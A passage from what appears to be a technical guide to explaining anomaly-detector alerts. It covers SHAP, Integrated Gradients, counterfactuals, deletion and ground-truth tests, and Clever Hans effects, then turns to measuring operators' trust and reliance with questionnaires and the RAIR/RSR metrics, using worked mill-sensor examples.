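If sensor 3 had instead dropped to −3.5 while sensor 4 correctly read 0, the network would have rebuilt both as −1.5, and the errors would again be 2.0 and 1.5. The split of the error between the two sensors depends on the network's weights and is the same whichever one fails. The errors show that the pair disagrees, so a display could group the two sensors and give the pair 98% of the score. To tell which one is wrong, the operator needs other evidence, such as another sensor that normally moves with them.

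*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect in artificial data where the fifth input is always the sum of the first two. If an autoencoder rebuilds the first input as the fifth minus the second, tampering with the fifth produces a large error in the first.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among the players. To apply them to an anomaly score, a program starts with every input at an ordinary value and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the score. It does this in every possible order and averages. For n inputs, with v(S) as the score when only the inputs in the set S have their actual values, input i receives

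φᵢ = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i

Suppose the ordinary values of coal feed and motor current in the toy mill are both 60, which gives a score of 0. Switching coal feed to 40 raises the score to 200, and then switching motor current to 80 raises it to 800, so coal feed adds 200 and motor current adds 600. If motor current is switched first, it adds 200 and coal feed adds 600. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 400.

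The number of sets doubles with each additional input, and one of Antwarg and colleagues' datasets, which covers warranty claims at a car manufacturer, has 1,000 inputs. They used Kernel SHAP, which tries a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear formula to the results. It takes the ordinary values from recorded background cases, of which they used 200 in their experiments.

Their method applies SHAP to the reconstructed values instead of the anomaly score. It selects the inputs with the largest errors, enough to cover about 80% of the total error. For each of these, it calculates how much every other input pushed the reconstructed value up or down. Inputs that pushed it away from the actual reading contributed to the anomaly, and those that pushed it closer offset the anomaly.

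In one example, a detector flags a large prescription of painkillers. The amount is 1 on a standardised scale, but the autoencoder reconstructed it as 0.01. The patient was 30, had no illnesses and had received his last prescription five days earlier, which all lowered the expected amount. A recent car accident raised it. An investigator who sees these factors can judge whether the accident justifies the prescription, whereas the reconstruction error alone shows only that the amount is unusual.

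The method also helps with the four sensors. If the background values are 0, it attributes the rebuilt value of sensor 3 to sensor 4, which contributed 4/7 × 3.5 = 2.0, and attributes none of the rebuilt value of sensor 4 to sensor 3. This correctly identifies sensor 4 as the faulty one, but only because 3.5 is far from the background value. In the toy mill, 40 and 80 are equally far from the background value of 60, so the attributions don't show which sensor is faulty. SHAP is therefore best at identifying a faulty sensor when that sensor's reading is unusual by itself, and a simple limit might catch such a fault anyway.

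Antwarg and colleagues also applied SHAP to the total error. In most cases, the inputs with the highest SHAP values also had the largest reconstruction errors. A team that only needs a ranked list of sensors may therefore gain little from the extra computation.

### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients compares a case x with a baseline b, a reference case in which nothing is unusual. It moves in a straight line from b to x and adds up how sensitive the output f is to each input along the way:

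IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα, for α from 0 to 1

The method needs derivatives, so it suits neural networks. An isolation forest's score changes in jumps, and its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

The result can depend entirely on the baseline. For the mill readings of 40 and 80, each of these baselines is a normal case.

| Baseline (feed, current) | Coal feed's part of the score | Motor current's part |
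|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 | 400 | 400 |
| 40, 40 | 0 | 800 |
| 80, 80 | 800 | 0 |

*Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (2020) proposes comparing the anomaly with the nearest training case that the detector confidently rates as normal, which here would be 60 and 60. This rule makes the choice less arbitrary, but it doesn't establish what the readings would have been without the fault. If the coal feed really is 40, the right comparison is 40 and 40, and someone who knows the plant has to choose it.

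In *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, Sipple and Youssef (2022) report that a method based on Integrated Gradients made significantly smaller attribution errors than alternatives on labelled real-world data.

*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) considers detectors that predict a value y from other inputs x and treat a large gap f(x) − y as an anomaly. It raises a more basic objection, that Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple formula around a single case, do not explain that gap. These methods compare outputs at different values of x while y stays fixed, so y cancels out. A case where y matches the prediction can therefore receive the same attribution as one where y is far from it. Antwarg and colleagues partly avoid this problem by checking whether each input pushed the rebuilt value towards the actual reading or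 away from it.

### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation shows how the data would have had to look for no alert to be raised. A program searches for a case r that is close to the real case x, differs from it in few inputs and scores below the threshold. One way to express the search is

minimise distance(x, r) + λ · (number of changed inputs), subject to score(r) ≤ threshold

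where λ sets how strongly the search prefers few changes. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, built a search of this kind for unsupervised neural networks in computer security. They applied it to existing detectors for network traffic, system logs and logins. The traffic detector uses more than 100 statistics, so a reference case that differed slightly in all of them would be useless to an analyst.

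Even a short counterfactual may be one of several. The alert on the toy mill would disappear if motor current were 44, if coal feed were 76, or if motor current were 58 and coal feed 62. An operator who sees only the first may suspect the motor. Showing two or three alternatives would make the ambiguity visible.

Similar past cases are easiest to find for a detector that already compares new cases with stored ones. D2Neighbors, studied in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), stores normal cases and scores a new one by its distance to the nearest of them. Each stored case j, at squared distance dⱼ, accounts for a share e^(−γdⱼ) / Σ e^(−γdₖ) of the score, where γ sets how quickly a case's influence falls with distance. With γ = 1 and squared distances of 4, 5 and 9, the shares are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The operator could look at the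 first two cases to see what the detector treats as normal.

Past alerts are often more informative than past normal cases if someone recorded their outcomes. If the past alerts most similar to a new one were planned stops, the operator can check whether the new one is too. Past alerts are the only explanation in the table that can add ground truth the detector never had. Whitten (2026) compares such precedents with LIME, SHAP and gradients for finding malicious changes in chip designs, and argues that general-purpose attributions may not give hardware engineers information they can act on.

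### Surrogate rules and generated text

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the detector. LIME builds one for a single alert by creating many altered copies of the flagged case, running each through the detector and fitting a linear formula to the scores.

A surrogate can also describe the detector as a whole. In *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* (2021), Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides present PROTEUS, a program that uses at most ten inputs to imitate any unsupervised detector. The detector first labels the recorded cases. Because few are anomalous, PROTEUS makes slightly altered copies of the flagged cases and keeps those that the detector still flags. It then tries 1,800 combinations of ways to select inputs and train a classifier, which takes about 90,000 training runs. Finally, it reports how well the best classifier imitates the detector on unseen cases. It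 lowers this estimate because the best of many attempts usually looks better than it is.

The estimate measures how closely the surrogate agrees with the detector, so if the detector flags planned stops, a surrogate that agrees with it perfectly will flag them too. This helps engineers, because a rule such as "alerts when all readings are near zero" would show them the problem at once. Operators should see the agreement figure next to the rule, since the rule can be wrong about the alert they are looking at.

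Engineers can also give a language model the readings, an attribution and perhaps the maintenance manual, and have it write a short explanation. The explanation can suggest causes because manuals describe faults such as clogged mills, which are not described in the detector's training data. But the language model does not calculate the anomaly score, so an explanation that restates an attribution is at best as faithful as that attribution. Any cause it suggests is a guess, and the screen should label it as a guess. Engineers can do a simple check by altering the attribution so that another sensor dominates and seeing whether the explanation changes accordingly.

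### Deletion tests

A deletion test replaces the inputs that an explanation names and measures how far the anomaly score drops. If the explanation is faithful, the drop should be large. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* replaces the named parts of a recording X₁ with the autoencoder's rebuilt version X̂₁:

X₂ = M·X̂₁ + (1 − M)·X₁

M is 1 for the named parts and 0 elsewhere. The autoencoder then rebuilds X₂ as X̂₂, and the faithfulness score is

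FF = max(1 − error(X̂₂, X₂) / error(X̂₁, X₁), 0)

A score of 0 means that the replacement did not reduce the error at all, and 1 means that it removed the error completely.

For the four sensors, the total squared error is 6.38. Replacing sensor 3 with its rebuilt value of 2 lowers the error to 1.28, so FF is 0.80. Replacing sensor 4 instead lowers it to 2.17, so FF is 0.66. The explanation that names sensor 3 gets the higher FF, even though sensor 3 is healthy. This is correct as a description of the detector, whose score falls further when sensor 3 changes, but it would mislead anyone who used FF to locate the fault.

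The acoustic study compared two ways of training an autoencoder on the sound of an industrial wood planer. The standard version rebuilds complete recordings. In the masked version, random patches covering 30% of each recording are hidden, and the autoencoder fills them in from the surrounding sound. The researchers trained each version five times, applied six explanation methods, and compared the results with the intervals that people marked as anomalous in 46 recordings.

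| Autoencoder | Average AUC | Best F-score against human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 ± 0.032 | 0.55 |
| Masked | 0.864 ± 0.048 | 0.63 |

The masked version also had higher faithfulness scores with every explanation method. Its plain reconstruction error scored highest, ahead of more elaborate methods such as Integrated Gradients. The difference in AUC was smaller than the variation between training runs, so masking did not clearly worsen detection.

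These results favour masking, but the deletion test is biased towards reconstruction error because it overwrites the largest errors, which are the ones the error map highlights. One version of the test also replaced only segments that overlapped with the human marks, so it measured agreement with people as well as faithfulness. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, cautions that comparisons with human marks usually measure plausibility, because they reflect what people expect rather than how the model produces its output.

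A deletion test also needs a control, since replacing almost any input with an ordinary value may lower the anomaly score. Antwarg and colleagues included one in their test on 400 anomalies from each of two datasets. They replaced inputs with either the input's average or its rebuilt value and measured the mean score.

| Inputs replaced | Card payments: average | Card payments: rebuilt | Network traffic: average | Network traffic: rebuilt |
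|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 0.0252 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Largest error only | 0.0197 | 0.0197 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| Chosen with SHAP | 0.0173 | 0.0173 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Chosen with LIME | 0.0189 | 0.0187 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 |
| Chosen at random | 0.0181 | 0.0182 | 0.0017 | 0.0004 |

On card payments, replacing the inputs chosen with SHAP with reconstructed values lowered the anomaly score by 31%, compared with 28% for randomly chosen inputs and 26% for those chosen with LIME. SHAP's advantage was statistically significant, but the 31% drop would have looked far more impressive without the random inputs for comparison.

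On network traffic, replacing inputs with their averages raised the anomaly score no matter which inputs the researchers chose. An average can conflict with the remaining readings, just as a fault does. If the toy mill runs steadily at 80 and 80, replacing motor current with its average of 60 creates an anomaly. Rebuilt values usually fit the other readings better, which is a good reason to use them in the test.

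### Tests with known causes

If researchers create the anomalies themselves, they can compare an explanation with the true cause. Antwarg and colleagues did this with 5,000 anomalies in their artificial data, where they changed one input so that it no longer equalled the sum of two others. They counted an explanation as correct if it identified the set of all three related inputs. Their method did this in all but 7 cases, and in every case after they enlarged the background set. The test shows that the method finds the broken relationship, but not that it can identify which of the three inputs was altered.

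In a later study, also at Ben-Gurion University, Antwarg Friedman, Galed and colleagues used anomalies with more complicated causes (*Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth*, 2024). They took four digital circuits and reversed one logic gate at a time. A case was anomalous if the altered circuit gave a different output from the original. An algorithm then traced the wrong output back through the gates to the circuit's inputs, at each step finding the smallest group of values that would change the result if flipped. The inputs it reached served as the true explanation.

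The table shows R-precision. If three inputs truly influenced the wrong output, R-precision is the share of those three that appear in the explanation's top three.

| Circuit | Inputs | Kernel SHAP | Sampling SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C17 | 5 | 80% | 79% | 51% |
| 74182 | 9 | 65% | 69% | 45% |
| 74283 | 9 | 68% | 65% | 50% |
| 74181 | 14 | 63% | 69% | 12% |

Both versions of SHAP usually put a relevant input at or near the top of the list. But in the three larger circuits, about a third of the inputs they listed were irrelevant. LIME did significantly worse overall and nearly failed on the largest circuit.

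Results could be worse in a real plant. The experiment used a program that looked up each case in the circuit's table of correct outputs instead of a trained autoencoder, so the detector made no errors of its own. The researchers also used the known answers to choose the size of the background set. But logic circuits have many abrupt interactions, so a mill's sensors may be easier to explain.

A team can run a small test of this kind with the planted faults it already uses to measure detection. The engineers swap the motor current in 200 ordinary readings and count how often the explanation identifies motor current. Antwarg Friedman and colleagues warn that treating the altered input as the only correct answer ignores its relationships with other inputs. In the toy mill, an explanation that gives equal weight to coal feed and motor current fairly describes the broken relationship. Engineers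 should therefore count separately how often the right group of sensors comes first and how often the right sensor does.

### Stability under small changes

An explanation method should give nearly identical explanations for two nearly identical cases, and for two runs on the same case. LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP draw altered copies of the case at random, so repeating a run can change the ranking of the sensors. The choice of background set can also change the ranking.

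To test stability, engineers add noise about as large as the sensors' ordinary measurement error, recalculate the explanation and compare the top few inputs. If the top three sensors are A, B and C before the noise and A, B and D after it, the explanations share two of four sensors, an overlap of 50%. They can repeat this for a few hundred alerts, leaving out cases where the noise lowers the score below the threshold. Han and colleagues rate four earlier methods, including LIME, as unstable and their own as stable.

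Irrelevant inputs can also make explanations less reliable. In the circuit study, adding meaningless inputs barely affected Kernel SHAP. On circuit 74182, its robustness measure, where lower is better, stayed near 0.42 with two, four or six added inputs, while LIME's rose from 1.2 to 2.2. Antwarg and colleagues similarly found that LIME ranked a pure noise input higher than SHAP did on both datasets they tested.

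A stable explanation can be consistently misleading. In the example with four sensors, the error shares point to sensor 3 every time the pair disagrees, no matter how much noise the engineers add.

### Correct alerts for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people asking. Researchers use the name for models that give correct answers for irrelevant reasons. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared explanations with marked defects and found that every type of detector it examined showed the effect in at least some cases. Combining several detectors reduced it.

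Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, looked for the effect in a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder trained together with a second network that learns to tell rebuilt pictures from real ones. They trained it on photographs of flawless hazelnuts and screws. When they used labels to find the best possible threshold, it correctly classified 90% of the hazelnut pictures and 80% of the screw pictures. They then used LIME and SHAP to check whether the highlighted areas matched the marked defects.

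In many pictures, the explanations did not highlight the defect. In four screws that the detector had correctly flagged, the strongest attributions lay where there was no defect, and in one of these, both methods gave low values to the damaged thread. The network also reconstructed the top of one hazelnut poorly, and both methods highlighted that area rather than a cut in the shell. An inspector who saw only the alerts would have counted these detections as successes.

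The explanations also have a weakness, because they break down a different quantity from the one that triggers an alert. The detector's score is the largest error at any single pixel, whereas the explanations divide up the average squared error. A small scratch could contain the worst pixel and trigger the alert while a blurred edge adds up to more error overall. Some alerts may therefore have been triggered by a real defect even though the explanation mainly highlighted something else.

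Kauffmann and colleagues used explanations to predict a failure. They trained D2Neighbors on photographs of flawless products and explained its alerts for five product types on which it did well. The highlighted pixels lay mostly on the real defects, but part of the score came from the background. The researchers then rewrote each picture as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, which leaves the score unchanged but lets them divide it among the patterns. The background contribution came mostly from the finest patterns, which amount to pixel noise.

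If a detector depends on fine noise, smoothing the pictures should make it perform worse. The researchers tested this by switching to a better program for shrinking the pictures, which smooths out jagged edges. They also tested PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, and tried blurring every picture slightly before the detector scored it as a remedy.

| Detector | F1-score with original resizing | F1-score with smoother resizing |
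|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Without the blur, the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. The pictures were better, but they contained less noise, which lowered the scores and left many defects below the threshold. Tests on the original pictures could not have revealed this problem, because the detector performed well on them. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

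A detector can also inherit such a flaw from a network trained by someone else. Kauffmann and colleagues examined PubMedCLIP, which turns X-rays into lists of features, and found that it rated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar partly because both had text printed on them. A supervised classifier built on these features wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays from one of its two data sources. An unsupervised detector that measures distances between the same features would also be susceptible to the printed text, although the 40% figure applies only to the supervised classifier.

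The explanations revealed these flaws only because somebody recognised the highlighted features as irrelevant. Fine patterns that are noise in a photograph of a bottle might be the scratches the inspector is looking for on polished metal. The form of the explanation also mattered. A single heat map from D2Neighbors would have reassured most inspectors, since the brightest area usually covered the defect. The detector's dependence on noise became clear when the researchers averaged over all the anomalies and separated coarse patterns from fine ones. That analysis is a job for engineers, before deployment and again whenever the cameras or the software change.

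## Measuring operators' trust and reliance

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness without helping an operator judge an alert, so a team has to study the operators as well as the detector. Researchers measure trust by asking operators about it, and reliance by recording what they do. Both results are hard to interpret unless the team also knows how often the detector is right.

Suppose a station's operators give a detector an average trust rating of 5 out of 7 and act on 80% of its alerts. If 90% of the alerts are real, both figures look reasonable. If only 8% are real, the operators may trust the detector far too much, or they may act on most alerts because a missed fault is expensive or procedures require it.

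Trust is also a weak predictor of reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), leaving about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues note in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that trust may not perfectly predict whether people comply with alarms, although designers routinely treat trust as a goal.

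### The Jian questionnaire

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from a US Air Force report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the journal version in 2000. The questionnaire has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system behaves in an underhanded manner".

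Some researchers calculate a single score by subtracting each distrust rating from 8 and then averaging all 12 numbers. Others average the trust and distrust items separately. Operators with different views can get the same single score. For example, an operator who rates every statement 4 gets a score of 4. So does one whose ratings average 5 on the seven trust items and 5.4 on the five distrust items, because (7 × 5 + 5 × 2.6) / 12 = 4. The first operator has no strong views, while the second might believe the alerts but worry about what the detector misses.

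Jian and colleagues regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this with 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. They used factor analysis to find which answers rose and fell together. A model with one factor fitted the answers poorly, and the fit became acceptable only with separate factors for trust and distrust. A team that uses Jian and colleagues' questionnaire should therefore report separate scores for trust and distrust.

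*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) is more favourable and calls the questionnaire valid and reliable. In two studies with 270 people each, participants read short descriptions of AI systems that performed well or badly, or that acted with more or less integrity. The trust scores clearly reflected these differences and predicted whether people said they would follow the system. But participants never used the systems, so the studies tested whether trust scores predict intentions, not behaviour. The paper also introduces a three-item version, which is more practical for repeated measurements during a shift.

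Some of the statements fit an anomaly detector poorly. Operators may not know how to answer when asked whether a program that scores sensor readings is underhanded. Researchers often reword such items, but Scharowski and colleagues warn that this can change what a questionnaire measures, and that researchers rarely check whether it has.

### Körber's questionnaire

Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) has 19 statements in six groups. The groups cover the system's reliability, how understandable it is, the developers' intentions, familiarity with similar systems, a general tendency to trust automation, and trust in this particular system. Researchers reverse the scores for negative statements and average each group separately. Typical statements are "The system works reliably", "The developers are trustworthy" and "I was able to understand why things happened".

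Körber defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions, whether or not the person can monitor it or intervene. This definition suits operators who cannot check an alert. The questionnaire's separate groups of questions also suit studies of explanations, because an explanation might make a detector seem easier to understand without making it seem more reliable. However, the answers record only whether operators feel they understand the detector, so an operator who sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation may give a high rating.

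Neither questionnaire fully meets the standards for good scale development. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot research, reports that Körber's questionnaire meets 62% of a checklist of these standards. Körber added two items after finishing the analysis and did not confirm the grouping of the items with a second test. The same database gives the Jian questionnaire 46%. Its reviewers note that Jian and colleagues tested single words, while the final questionnaire uses full statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested those statements.

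Neither questionnaire has separate items for alerts and silence, so an operator who doubts most alerts but assumes that silence means there is no fault can't express both views. A team can keep the original items and add two questions: "Out of 100 alerts, how many do you think are real?" and "Out of ten real faults, how many do you think raise an alert?" The team can compare the first answer directly with an audit. If operators answer 50 and the audit finds that only 8 in 100 alerts are real, the operators overtrust the alerts, which a rating of 5 out of 7 could not have shown.

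### Agreement and switching

The simplest measures of reliance don't require ground truth. *Agreement* is the share of all decisions that match the detector's output. *Switching* covers only cases where the person first disagreed with the detector, and is the share of those in which the person changed sides. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives both as formulas:

agreement = decisions that match the detector / all decisions

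switching = decisions changed to match the detector / all initial disagreements

To measure how often people switch their answers, researchers need two judgements for each case. The person first judges the data without the detector's output, then sees the output and can change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used a multi-step procedure like this.

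Agreement and switching rates measure how much a detector influences an operator, but not whether that influence is good. An operator who accepts every output scores 100% on both, even if the detector is useless.

### RAIR and RSR

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) compares the two judgements with the ground truth. If the only possible answers are "real event" and "no real event", exactly one side is right when the person and the detector disagree. This leaves four possible outcomes.

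| First judgement | Detector | Person switches | Person holds firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the detector | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Each row gives one measure. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in the top row in which the person switches. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in the bottom row in which the person holds firm:

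RAIR = switches to a correct output / cases where the person was first wrong and the detector right

RSR = correct first judgements kept / cases where the person was first right and the detector wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal. They leave out cases where the person and the detector agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the detector influenced the final answer. An older approach, used in ten of the 22 reviewed experiments, counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone.

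Schemmer and colleagues developed the measures for an experiment in which a supervised classifier labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The formulas use only the person's two judgements, the program's output, and the correct answer, so they also work for an unsupervised detector once a threshold turns its scores into alerts.

### An example with 20 alerts

Suppose an operator judges a set of recorded cases without knowing which ones raised an alert, then judges each case again after seeing the detector's output. The set includes 20 alerts, 14 of them real faults and 6 false alarms.

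| What happened | Alerts | Right at first | Switches to the detector | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 14 | 9 | 3 of 5 | 12 |
| False alarm | 6 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 |

The operator first overlooked 5 of the 14 real faults, then changed that judgement for 3 of them, so RAIR is 3/5 = 0.6. The operator initially judged 4 of the 6 false alarms correctly as harmless but kept only one of those judgements, so RSR is 1/4 = 0.25.

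Before seeing the output, the operator agreed with the detector on 11 of the 20 cases (55%), made up of 9 real faults and 2 false alarms that the operator also took for faults. Afterwards the operator agreed on 17 (85%). Accuracy stayed at 13 of 20 (65%) because the operator accepted three more real faults but also three more false alarms. Accepting every alert would have given 70% accuracy. The operator relied more on the detector without becoming more accurate, which a measure of agreement alone would miss.

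The operator's accuracy is the same as before, but they now catch 12 faults instead of 9 and make 5 wasted checks instead of 2. If a missed fault is ten times as bad as a wasted check, the total harm falls from the equivalent of 52 wasted checks to 25. RAIR and RSR show where the change came from, but the team has to decide how bad each kind of error is.

If RAIR and RSR add up to more than 1, the person switches more readily when the detector is right than when it is wrong. Someone who switches at random on a share q of all disagreements has an expected RAIR of q and an expected RSR of 1 − q, so the expected sum is 1. In the example, the sum is 0.85, because the operator switched on 60% of the correct disputed alerts and 75% of the wrong ones.

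This check also changes how a high RSR should be interpreted. Participants in the hotel-review experiment who saw no explanations had an RSR of 0.72, which Schemmer and colleagues took as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. But their RAIR was 0.30, and the two summed to 1.01. They kept their first answer about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, so the high RSR seems to reflect a general reluctance to change answers more than an ability to recognise wrong advice.

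Results for a single operator are also very uncertain. An RSR of 1 out of 4 has a 95% interval from about 5% to 70%. An operator who makes no correct first judgements on the detector's errors has no RSR, because the formula would divide by zero. Teams should report the counts behind each measure and combine cases across operators before drawing conclusions.

### When the ground truth is missing

On a normal shift, software can record whether an operator acts on each alert and calculate agreement. If it also records the operator's first judgement, it can calculate switching. It can't calculate RAIR or RSR, because nobody knows yet whether the operator or the detector was right. A team can calculate these only for cases that an inspection or repair later resolves, and for seeded cases, in which it has planted a fault or chosen a recorded event with a known cause.

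Cases resolved later can be badly misleading if the operator's decision determines which ones get resolved. Suppose the station inspects only the alerts the operator finally accepts. In the example with 20 alerts, it would inspect 17 and learn nothing about the three the operator dismissed. The inspected alerts include three faults that the operator overlooked at first and then accepted, so RAIR appears to be 1. They also include three false alarms that the operator recognised at first and then accepted, so RSR appears to be 0.

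Every operator, good or bad, would get these values because the data exclude all dismissed alerts. The team therefore also needs to investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts, as it would in an audit of the detector.

Seeded cases avoid this problem, but an operator who believes a planted fault is real may shut down a healthy mill, so planted faults belong in a simulator or a replay of old data. The detector must also process the planted readings. If researchers reverse its output to create an error, the score and explanation won't match the data, and operators may notice that mismatch rather than the error being tested.

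### Running a reliance test

A team can run a small test with recorded data in six steps:

1. Collect cases whose causes are known from inspections, repair records or planting. Include correct alerts, false alarms, correct silence and misses.
2. Assign operators at random to see either the detector's output alone or the output with an explanation.
3. Show each operator the usual data without the detector's output, and ask for a judgement and an action.
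4. Show the output, with the explanation for those assigned to it, and ask both questions again. Give no feedback until the end.
5. Have everyone fill in the trust questionnaire after the last case.
6. Calculate accuracy before and after, RAIR and RSR, separately for alerts and for silence. Compare the final accuracy with the accuracy of always following the detector.

The test includes silent cases, where the detector raises no alert, to keep operators' first judgements independent. If every case were an alert, operators would know the detector's output before seeing it. Silent cases also test whether operators rely on the absence of an alert. In these cases, RSR is the share of initially spotted misses that the operator still reports after learning that the detector raised no alert.

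The proportion of right and wrong outputs shown to participants affects the results. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was 86% accurate but chose equal numbers of its right and wrong outputs, so participants saw one that was right half the time. This gave the researchers more errors to study, since a random selection of 16 reviews would have contained only about two. But people may rely less on a program that seems to err so often, and accuracy in the test doesn't predict accuracy on the job.

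In the example, 70% of the alerts were real and the operator's accuracy stayed at 65%. If only 8% were real and the operator treated real faults and false alarms the same way as in the example, accuracy would fall from 66% before seeing the output to 22% afterwards. Operators would probably adjust to the lower precision, so the 22% is not a forecast. A team can compare two displays using a balanced set of alerts, but it needs a realistic mix to predict performance at work.

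Operators who are unsure often ask a colleague or send someone to look, but a test that allows only "real" or "not real" leaves out these options. Operators may guess instead, and RAIR and RSR then partly measure guesses. If the test includes an option to escalate, the team can count how often operators use it when the detector is right and when it is wrong. Escalating a false alarm is a much smaller mistake than stopping the mill, because it wastes only a walk to check.

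To separate the effect of an explanation from that of the detector's output, a study needs a group that sees no explanation. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, included such a group in a study of a supervised detector for attacks on drones. Participants who saw only the detector's verdict already agreed with it 74% of the time, compared with 86% for those who also had a dashboard of explanations. The same comparison would work for an unsupervised detector, because the method doesn't depend on how the detector learned.

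Teams should also check RAIR and RSR separately before concluding that an explanation helps. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but participants overruled wrong advice no more often. An average can improve because people follow a mostly correct system more often, even if they are no better at catching its mistakes.

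Asking for a first judgement can change behaviour, because it makes people examine the data before they see the detector's output. In a control room, the alert usually comes first. The team could test whether this matters by adding a third group that sees the output immediately and gives only one judgement. The team can't calculate RAIR or RSR for that group, but it can compare the group's accuracy with the final accuracy of the other two.

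The participants should be the people who will receive the alerts. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, who may have no basis for a good first judgement about a mill. But most plants have few operators. To estimate an RSR near 50% to within about 10 percentage points, a team needs roughly 100 cases in which the operator's first judgement was right and the detector was wrong. If there are eight operators, and their first judgements are right for two thirds of the detector's errors, each operator would have to see about 19 errors. The true number is somewhat higher, because judgements by the same person tend to be similar.

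## Testing whether explanations improve operators' decisions

Researchers test whether explanations help by comparing people who see only a detector's output with people who also see an explanation. Very few have done this with an unsupervised detector. Most experiments used supervised classifiers, which predict the same thing the participant has to decide, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. An unsupervised detector only flags the payment as unusual, so the operator still has to decide whether it is fraudulent.

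### The case for explanations

After an alert from a production line, an engineer may face thousands of sensor signals without knowing where to begin. Schemmer and colleagues argue that an explanation can narrow the search to a few signals, and they cite research suggesting that people can process only about four variables at once. A counterfactual explanation also shows what normal values would have looked like, which the engineer may not know.

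Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, add that an explanation lets people judge the basis for an alert. Suppose an explanation attributes a mill alert mostly to motor current, and the operator knows that a technician replaced the current sensor that morning. The operator can then discount the alert. An explanation can also draw attention to a reading the operator would have overlooked.

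If these arguments are right, people who see explanations should make better decisions, and probably make them faster and with less effort.

### An unsupervised detector of unusual taxi traffic

Schemmer and colleagues found no earlier test of this kind, so they ran one. They trained an autoencoder on hourly records of New York taxi trips and used it to find anomalies in the 2018 records. Participants then looked at eight of these anomalies and judged whether extreme weather had caused each one. Four were caused by extreme weather, three by public holidays, and one by neither.

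Both groups saw charts of six measures, such as the number of trips and tips as a share of the fare, for the unusual hours and the three weeks before them. For about three of these measures, one group also saw a line showing what values would have avoided the alert. The researchers called these lines "expected values" rather than counterfactuals. Beforehand, both groups learned typical patterns, such as that people take fewer taxis in a storm but tip more. The researchers had added these lessons after five machine-learning experts told them that the gap between the actual and expected values did not provide enough information.

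| Measure | Without explanation | With counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| Time per anomaly | 30.9 s | 25.9 s |
| Self-rated effort caused by the display | 3.21 | 3.82 |

The explanations raised the average from 4.4 correct answers out of eight to 5.6. Guessing would give an average of four, so the group without explanations did little better than chance. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.021), but the differences in time and effort were not.

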